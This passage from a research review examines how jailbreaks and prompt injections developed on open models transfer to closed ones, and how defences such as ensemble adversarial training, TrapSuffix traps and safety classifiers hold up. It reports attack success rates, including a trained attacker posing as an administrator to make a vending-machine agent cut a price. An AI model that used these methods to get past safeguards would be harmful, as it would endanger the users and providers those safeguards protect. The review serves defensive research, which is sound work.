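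On GPT-5.6-Terra, 18.3% of the trained model's injections succeeded, and at least one of ten succeeded in 45.0% of test cases. Yin and colleagues then tested the trained model, without further training, on six models it had not trained against, from developers including Google, Meta and OpenAI. At least one of ten injections succeeded in 21.8% to 95.4% of cases, depending on the model. Before training, the attacker had scored zero on five of the six and 0.2% on the other.

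This kind of transfer differs from replaying a suffix. The trained model writes a new injection for each task, so its skill at writing injections transfers even if no single injection does. It does not need to see a new target's replies first, so the target's provider may have no warning. OpenAI could have noticed the training queries, but Google and Meta could not have noticed anything until the attacks arrived.

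Updating the target model gave limited protection. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its success rate per injection from 14.2% to 61.9%. The attacker then succeeded 45.4% of the time on Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta describes as more resistant to injection.

Some of these numbers probably overstate the danger. Three of the six unseen targets were "flash" models, a label developers give to faster, cheaper versions. The attacker also trained on one part of the benchmark that supplied the test. Its success rate per injection on GPT-5.6-Terra fell from 18.3% on that benchmark to 10.4% on AgentDojo, which it had not trained on. That is still more than twice the rate Hofer and colleagues' direct search achieved on the older GPT-5, though the two used different selections of AgentDojo tasks.

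OpenAI has trained a much larger attacker for its own use. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it against many defending models at once, with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a commercial model. The attacker found working injections against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. After practising on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, it posed as an administrator and got the real machine to cut a price to 50 cents.

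In this programme, the attacker's skill transferred better than the individual attacks it wrote. An early version of the attacker trained against nine models, and the attacks it found for one often failed on the others. Attacks collected from GPT-Red's training succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, as the robustness view would predict.

GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from the Gray Swan competition. Yin and colleagues' far smaller attacker had a higher success rate against GPT-5.6-Terra on both of their benchmarks. The tasks differ too much to rank the attackers, but a low success rate for a strong attacker on one set of tasks evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

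Open weights probably add more to this route than to the other ways of attacking a closed model. Some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models, but those companies can inspect the training data and stop the job, whereas an attacker can train a downloaded model on anything. Still, Yin and colleagues' starting model was useless as an attacker before training, and a similar small model might have worked as well, so their results do not suggest that the starting model itself was dangerous.

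### Using the open model instead

An attacker who jailbreaks an open surrogate already has a harmful answer from a model on their own computer, so transferring the attack is worthwhile only if the closed model would give a better one. The attacker may not need to jailbreak the open model, because a modest amount of fine-tuning removes its refusals.

On some subjects, an open model can perform almost as well as a closed one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. On questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology, chosen for their relevance to biological weapons, the open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model.

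*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that attackers will use both a weaker open model with no safeguards and a stronger closed model with many. Such attackers might never need to jailbreak the closed model if each question they send it looks harmless.

Misusing an open model can replace many jailbreaks of a closed one, but not prompt injections, because someone who wants a stranger's agent to send money has to attack whichever model the stranger uses. An estimate of marginal risk therefore has to treat jailbreaks and prompt injections separately.

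### The policy dispute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, argues that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, and that these flaws are harder to find using closed models alone because their providers control and monitor use. For the same reason, McKenzie and colleagues recommend that companies not release their filters or "close siblings" of them, and build filters unlike anything an attacker could use as a stand-in.

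Hofer and colleagues disagree when it comes to optimised injections, and call the lack of query access to the target a meaningful barrier. Wallace and colleagues also say that optimised suffixes do not transfer easily to new models.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) present an open-model developer's position in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open GLM models, wrote it with Concordia AI, an AI safety group. They hold that a release adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Their list of misuse risks covers lost oversight, removable safeguards and unlabelled AI content, but not attacks on closed models. They do describe a related danger, in which flaws in a popular open model spread to the products built on it.

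The two sides are partly discussing different attacks. The barrier that Hofer and colleagues found applies much more to optimised suffixes than to readable conversations, and Yin and colleagues' trained attacker overcame it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its claim to "similar" models and doesn't estimate how often such attacks succeed.

Tse and colleagues propose matching scrutiny to a model's distance from the closed frontier, with intensive testing for models that exceed it and lighter measures for those well below. That distance is a reasonable guide to a model's dangerous knowledge, but a poor guide to whether attacks developed with it will transfer. Yin and colleagues needed only a four-billion-parameter model, far below the frontier, for their attacks. Testing that model before release would not have helped much, because its attacks failed until someone trained it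 further.

Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. The risk from transfer could grow this way if each new model family gave attackers another surrogate to combine with the rest. Tests on image models support this idea, but nobody has measured the effect for attacks on closed language models over a series of real releases.

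### What defenders gain

The developer of a closed model can use open models to learn which flaws an outsider could find, even though it has full access to its own model and doesn't need a surrogate to search it. Before a release, it can run attacks found on open models against the new model and fix the flaws that the successful ones exploit. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about red teams, which can imitate real attackers more closely by using the same public tools.

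Outside researchers gain more, because they have no other way to look inside a capable model. Yin and colleagues tested their attacker on a version of Qwen with a published defence meant to withstand injections that adapt to it. They found that 49.0% of the injections succeeded, which is useful for the defence's users to know. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that closed developers often adopt safety techniques first developed on open models.

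Attacks written by a trained model can also serve as training data. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. On a test of attacks containing text that imitates the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had no such training. Other changes between the two models may account for some of the gain. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, so smaller developers who want to do this will need an open attacker. Yin and colleagues suggest using theirs but did not test it for this purpose.

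These benefits are greater for users of closed models. When someone finds a flaw that an open and a closed model share, the closed model's provider can fix it for all its users at once. The open model's developer can publish a corrected version, but cannot recall the old one or make anyone switch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that open weights allow more open testing, but also that none of the safeguards closed developers rely on gives reliable assurance once weights are public.

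Staged release could give closed developers some warning of attacks that transfer to their models. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened it to paying customers, and published the weights last. If closed developers were among the early testers, they could check which attacks on the new model also worked on their own models before attackers had the weights.

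### Open models that are close behind, or closely related

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that open models trail closed ones by less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at several months.

A short lag between closed and open models makes jailbreaking a closed model less worthwhile, because an attacker who waits a few months can download an open model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards. The closed model's refusals then block access only to abilities that open models have not yet matched. Waiting doesn't help with prompt injection, and a short lag makes it easier if anything, since more capable open models tend to write better attacks. If newer open models are also harder to break, attacks developed on them should transfer to more targets.

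How closely the open and closed models are related may matter more than the lag. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes an attacker trained to work on a target over several turns of conversation. After training against OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20B, it succeeded on the first attempt 76.1% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini and 71.1% on GPT-4o. After training against Google's open Gemma 3, it succeeded about 70% of the time on two Gemini 2.5 models. An attacker trained only against open models can therefore succeed against some closed ones, although these four were well behind the frontier by the time the study appeared.

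High attack success rates on related models do not prove that the relationship caused them, because the targets may have been easy for any such attacker. An attacker trained on a mixture of models also transferred strongly to closed models from other families. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) controls for this better, in attacks on models that accept images. It paired two closed models with open ones from the same developers, then repeated the test with randomly chosen pairs. The attacks worked better with the matched pairs.

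A company that sells a closed model can reduce this exposure by not releasing the weights of a closely related model, or by training the two differently. It has less control over related models that others make, such as copies distilled without permission.

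## Defending with ensemble adversarial training and model diversity

Developers can defend a model against transferred attacks by training it on such attacks, or by combining models that fail in different ways. Researchers first developed both approaches for image classifiers. They also found that a defence can look strong only because the attack used to test it was weak.

### How a model learns to hide its gradients

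Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout, because the model keeps changing. The cheapest are one-step attacks such as the fast gradient sign method.

A model can learn to label the attacked images correctly by becoming robust, so that no small change to an image alters its label. But its loss can instead become sharply curved near each training image, so that following the gradient there produces only a weak attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that training on one-step attacks tends to produce this curvature rather than robustness.

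The main example was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. A one-step attack using the model's own gradient caused a 69.6% error rate on the ordinary version but only 26.6% on the adversarially trained one. When the researchers moved the image a small random step before calculating the gradient, the error rate on the trained version rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attack more than a step along the gradient at the original image.

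Attacks transferred from ordinary networks caused error rates of up to 40.8% on the adversarially trained model, well above the 26.6% from a one-step attack using the model's own gradient. Papernot and colleagues had already seen this pattern on handwritten digits.

### Training on attacks from other models

In ensemble adversarial training, some of the training attacks are generated using other models that are already trained and stay fixed. The model being trained can't weaken these attacks by distorting its own loss, so it has to learn to resist them. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues picked a source at random from the current model and two or three fixed ones, then replaced half the batch with images attacked using that source.

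They tested the results with 20 attacks built on networks that were not used in the training. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Model and training | Unaltered images | One-step attack on its own gradient | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, its own attacks only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, plus two outside models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
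| Inception v3, plus three outside models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, its own attacks only | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, plus two outside models | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The worst transferred attack added 25 percentage points to the error rate of the ordinary Inception-ResNet v2, but only 7 points after ensemble adversarial training. Adding a third outside model to Inception v3's training barely helped against transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from attacks that don't depend on the model being trained, and only slightly from the variety of outside models.

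An Inception-ResNet trained with ensemble adversarial training ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 contest on defending against transferred attacks, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. But attackers with access to its weights could still break it with a multi-step attack about as easily as they could break a model trained only on attacks generated from itself.

Stronger transfer attacks also appeared. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports that ordinary networks rely on similar parts of an image, while defended ones rely on different parts. An attack fitted to ordinary surrogates can therefore miss the parts a defended target relies on. The paper's method optimises one change over many shifted copies of the image, so the attack depends less on particular locations. It fooled defended models much more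 often. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues amended their paper to warn that later transfer attacks had significantly reduced their models' accuracy.

### Making the members of an ensemble fail differently

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, so an attack has to fool enough of them to change the result. This helps little if the networks all share a weakness. Three methods address this by training the networks together and penalising a particular kind of similarity between them.

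Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), trains the members of an ensemble to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong labels. Given an image of a dog, all members should rank "dog" first, but if one ranks "cat" second, another should rank "truck" second. An attack that pushes the first member towards "cat" is then less likely to fool the other.

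*DVERGE* (2020) controls the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. For example, it slightly alters a photograph of a dog so that one ensemble member represents it internally much like a cat, then trains the other members to label the altered photograph a dog. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) explains that each member repeats this with every other member's features. The method resembles ensemble adversarial training, except that the models used to generate the altered images are also still being trained.

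*TRS* (2021) controls the angle between members' gradients and the smoothness of their losses. It is based on a theorem that limits how often a targeted attack can make two models both give the attacker's chosen label. The probability is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary images, and ℓ is the lowest loss either model gives the chosen label on an unaltered image. ε is the most the attacker can change an image, and B is an upper limit on the length of any gradient. S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients, and β measures roughness, or how fast a gradient can change as the image changes. The limit holds only when the denominator is positive.

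Suppose ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.2, ℓ = 4, ε = 0.5 and B = 2. If the gradients are parallel (S = 1) and β = 1, the limit is 11%. Making the gradients orthogonal (S = 0) lowers it only to 10%. Raising β to 8 then increases it to 68%. Orthogonal gradients therefore guarantee little unless the models are also smooth.

The angle matters so little here because the square root in the formula is the highest cosine that one step can have with both gradients at once. When the gradients are at right angles, this is still 0.71, so an attacker who can see both models can step halfway between the gradients and keep 71% of the effect on each, as long as the losses are roughly linear. An attacker who sees only one model and steps along its gradient would have no effect on the other. Gradients at right angles should therefore protect better against transferred attacks than against attacks on the whole ensemble.

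The *TRS* experiments tested the harder case, in which the attacker can see every member. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each ensemble labelled correctly, with ε measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the training controls | One step, ε = 0.02 | 50 steps, ε = 0.01 | 50 steps, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of wrong labels (ADP) | 58.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| Non-robust features (DVERGE) | 63.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 |
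| Gradient angle only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient angle and smoothness (TRS) | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

ADP and the angle-only method do well against one-step attacks but fail almost completely against 50-step attacks of the same total size. One-step adversarial training produced the same pattern. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that attackers could get around defences that rely on misleading gradients. DVERGE and TRS are more robust, but even TRS classifies only 15% of images correctly when pixels can change by about 5 on a scale of 255.

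These results don't settle how well diversity stops attacks transferred from an outside surrogate. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that ADP's developers had not tested it against adaptive black-box attacks, although an ensemble whose members share few weaknesses ought to resist them.

### Training against public models

*PubDef* focuses on the attacks that are hardest for a company to prevent by other means. The company can keep its weights secret and limit queries, but it can't stop anyone from building attacks on public models. PubDef therefore trains a classifier specifically on attacks from such models, with the goal of losing almost no accuracy on unmodified inputs.

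On ImageNet, the defence labelled 78% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 80% for an undefended model. Under the strongest transferred attack it scored 62%, while the best adversarially trained model scored 36%. Giving up protection against white-box attacks thus reduced the loss of accuracy on unaltered images and made the defence stronger against transferred attacks. The result depends on attackers using surrogates similar to those in the test, so a developer would have to repeat the test as new public models appear.

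The new surrogates may include other defended models. Wang and colleagues argue that defences with the same aim are left with the same weaknesses. Their strongest evidence comes from purifiers, which filter, compress or partly regenerate an image before a classifier sees it. With pixel changes of up to 4 on a scale of 255, attacks optimised without a purifier succeeded 16% of the time on average against eight purifiers. Attacks optimised through a ninth purifier succeeded 58% to 96% of the time against the same eight, averaging 79%. Switching between such purifiers at random would therefore give little protection.

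Transfer also depended on the strength of the surrogate, as the robustness view predicts. Attacks built through a simple averaging filter succeeded on only 7% to 13% of images against four of the five purifiers that regenerate images. However, all the purifiers fed the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had access to the classifier's gradients. A company that also kept its classifier secret would be harder to attack.

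The evidence is much weaker for adversarially trained classifiers. Direct attacks on four of them succeeded 30% of the time on average, but attacks transferred between them succeeded only 6% of the time. These classifiers seem to share some weaknesses, because the same basic attack transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to other ordinary classifiers less than half as often. But a 6% success rate does not support the claim in the paper's title that "One Breach Exposes the Family".

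### Whether to hide the defence

If defended surrogates work best against defended targets, a company might gain by hiding whether it has defended its model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* tests this idea with nine attacks on 163 classifiers. Defended CIFAR-10 models averaged 12.3% error without an attack and 14.8% under attacks from ordinary surrogates. Attacks from defended surrogates raised the error to 19.4–21.3%, although making the surrogate even more robust had no consistent effect. Tests that use only ordinary surrogates, as Tramèr and colleagues' main test did, can therefore make a defence look better than it is.

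The study then treats the choice of models as a game. The table gives the target's error rate, in per cent, for one attack on ImageNet.

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.8 | 36.4 |

If the company announces that it uses a defended model, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and causes a 36.4% error rate. If the company instead keeps its choice secret and uses an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, either surrogate causes a 36.1% error rate, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.3 percentage points.

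Secrecy helped in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most about 1 point. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. The study concludes that transparency can harm security, but the harm it found is tiny. To benefit from secrecy, the company must also run an undefended model some of the time, which few would accept for a security product. Hiding which defence a model uses might help more, but the game does not include that choice.

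### What changes with language models

The theorem behind TRS does not apply directly to language models, because it assumes a limit on how far the attacker can change the input. Image attacks fit this assumption because they have to leave the picture recognisable, but an adversarial suffix can be any string.

A model like GPT-5 would probably gain little protection against suffixes from training on public models' attacks, since the injections Hofer and colleagues optimised on Qwen3-4B already succeeded less than 2% of the time. Such training could help more against readable attacks. OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections resembles ensemble adversarial training, except that GPT-Red was still being trained.

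The warning about misleading gradients carries over most directly because GCG also relies on gradients. A developer can check for misleading gradients with attacks built on an undefended copy of the model or attacks that don't use gradients.

### Traps for suffix searches

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, describe a defence that misleads suffix searches. They chose 100 strings that rarely appear in ordinary text to serve as traps, then fine-tuned the model through a small add-on. The training made suffixes that contained a trap score better in the search than random ones, and made the gradient favour trap tokens. It also kept the loss for these suffixes too high for most jailbreaks to succeed. Because some searches stop as soon as refusals stop, the model was also trained to answer these suffixes with harmless text that is not a refusal. A search should then either fail or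 produce a suffix containing a trap, which the provider can detect.

Du and colleagues ran five suffix attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3-8B and Vicuna-13B, with 100 harmful requests each. They report that the average success rate fell from 53% to about 1%. (The paper's abstract says "below 0.01%", but its results give 0.01 as a proportion, which is 1%.)

Even the 1% figure counts a successful jailbreak as blocked if its suffix contains a trap. The models gave harmful answers in 124 of 1,500 attempts, or about 8%, and in 109 of those 124 the suffix contained a trap. One attack designed to transfer between models accounted for 91 of the 124 and still succeeded about 30% of the time. Tracing prevents harm only if the provider blocks suspicious prompts before the model answers. The calibration that Du and colleagues describe could flag up to a fifth of ordinary prompts.

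The defence does more than make gradients less useful to attackers. Random search, which needs no gradients, succeeded in 85% of attempts on the undefended models and 5% on the defended ones, counting traced jailbreaks as successes. Suffixes optimised on the undefended models also failed every time on the defended ones. One-step adversarial training had failed a similar test on images.

The test with an attacker who knows about the traps is less convincing. GCG failed on all 25 requests to the defended Qwen model, even when it avoided every trap and ran for 4,000 steps. But GCG had succeeded on only 28% of requests to the undefended model, while the random search had succeeded on 94%, so the random search would have been a much harder test.

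Du and colleagues also leave out attacks that work purely through their meaning, which have transferred best to recent closed models.

A model with traps may also be a worse surrogate. Suffixes built on the defended Llama 3 worked on three closed models 10.7% of the time on average, compared with 15.0% for the original. With Qwen, however, the defence left the average success rate on closed models unchanged and raised it on four open models. If the developer has already released the undefended weights, an attacker can keep using them.

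### Attacking a cheaper copy during training

Adversarial training of language models takes a lot of computation because it requires generating many attacks. Latent adversarial training reduces this by changing the model's internal activations instead of searching for tokens, but generating the attacks still takes about two-thirds of the computation.

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) build these attacks on a smaller copy of the model. They multiply each unit's activation by its gradient, in part of the network, to estimate how much the unit affects the loss. They then remove the lowest-scoring quarter of the units, optimise the attack on what remains and apply it to the full model.

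They tested the method on language models that classify text. On Pythia-1.4B, a small open model that they trained to judge film reviews, pruning cut the computation per training step by 20%. GCG succeeded against the trained model 33% of the time, compared with 26% without pruning and 97% without defence. Removing half the units raised GCG's success rate to 89%, and removing a random quarter raised it to 95%, so the pruned copy is useful only if it keeps the parts of the model that the attack exploits.

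These results fit Gupta and colleagues' finding that attacks on activations transfer between closely related models but not between independently trained ones. A lightly pruned copy still represents text in nearly the same coordinates as the original. Pruned copies therefore serve a different purpose from the outside models in ensemble adversarial training, which uses those models because their gradients are independent of the model being trained.

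He and colleagues also train far fewer parameters, and the full method cuts computing by an average of 29.6%. However, it gives less protection than standard latent adversarial training. On Llama 3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% after the standard training. The method would suit a developer without enough computing power for the standard training, but it has been tested only on classifiers, not on models that write answers.

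### Separate classifiers

Running several large language models for every token would be expensive, so the nearest practical equivalent to a diverse ensemble is one main model plus a separate classifier that screens requests. An attack then has to get past both models, and because they do different jobs, a suffix that makes the main model begin an affirmative answer will not necessarily make the classifier label the request harmless.

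In Du and colleagues' comparison, the classifier WildGuard cut the average success rate of the five attacks from 53% to about 0.4% by screening requests before the model answered. Unlike the 1% figure for the traps, this figure does not count traced jailbreaks as blocked. Llama Guard, another classifier, cut the rate only to 26%. WildGuard added about 2.3 seconds per request and 29 gigabytes of memory, while the traps added 16 megabytes and almost no delay.

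The low rate for WildGuard may not last once attackers optimise against the classifier too. The weights of WildGuard and Llama Guard are public, so an attacker can include either classifier in the search. Studies cited by He and colleagues found that small changes to the input altered the decisions of widely used safety classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues advise building filters unlike any public ones, which follows the same reasoning as using a diverse ensemble.

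### Many products on one base

Sharing a base model can undo this diversity. Wang and colleagues tested a vision-language model with three different vision encoders, all adversarially trained versions of CLIP. Direct attacks made the model answer questions about images wrongly 13% to 14% of the time. Attacks built on one defended encoder worked on another 6% to 12% of the time, keeping about half to nine-tenths of their effect. Attacks built on the original CLIP almost never worked on the defended encoders, so a shared base was not enough for transfer, and the similar defensive training must have mattered too.

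The attack success rate on a single product does not show this risk. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of working on any one of ten products. If the products' weaknesses are independent, an attack that breaks one product will break an average of 0.45 of the other nine. If the products all share the same weakness, it will break all nine. Testing each product separately would give a 5% success rate in both cases.

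The difference matters most when the shared base is public, because an attacker can search offline until an attack works and then use it on every product. Rearranging the weights before fine-tuning, as Tan and colleagues propose, reduces this transfer but does not eliminate it. Companies that use the same public filter or defensive add-on face a similar risk even if their main models are unrelated. They could measure this risk by building attacks on one product and replaying them on the others.
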